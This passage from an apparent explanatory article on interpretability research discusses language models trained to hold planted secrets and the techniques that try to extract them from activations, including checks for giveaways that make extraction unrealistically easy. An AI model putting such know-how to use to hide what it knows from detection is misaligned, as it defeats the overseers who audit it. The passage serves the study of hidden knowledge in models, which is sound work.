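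In an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained the word and gender models only on material related to the secret, and the techniques that read activations did unrealistically well. For the final version, they added ten times as much unrelated conversation. They still caution that a secret that emerges during long and varied training may be spread more widely through a model and harder to extract.

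*How to train your model organism* (2026) proposes checking for such giveaways before using a model as a test case. One check measures how well a classifier can distinguish the trained model's written reasoning on school mathematics problems from the original model's. A score near 50 percent means the planted behaviour has left no obvious mark on that reasoning. The other check compares the two models' activations, converts the differences into words and counts how many relate to the planted behaviour. Passing both checks rules out only the giveaways they test for, so here too a failed extraction proves little.

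Planted facts are therefore better for showing that an extractor is weak than for showing that it is strong. An extractor that misses an easily accessible planted fact is unlikely to find one that a model learned in ordinary training. But an extractor that recovers planted facts 90 percent of the time may do much worse on natural ones, and nobody can measure the difference without another way to determine what the model knows.
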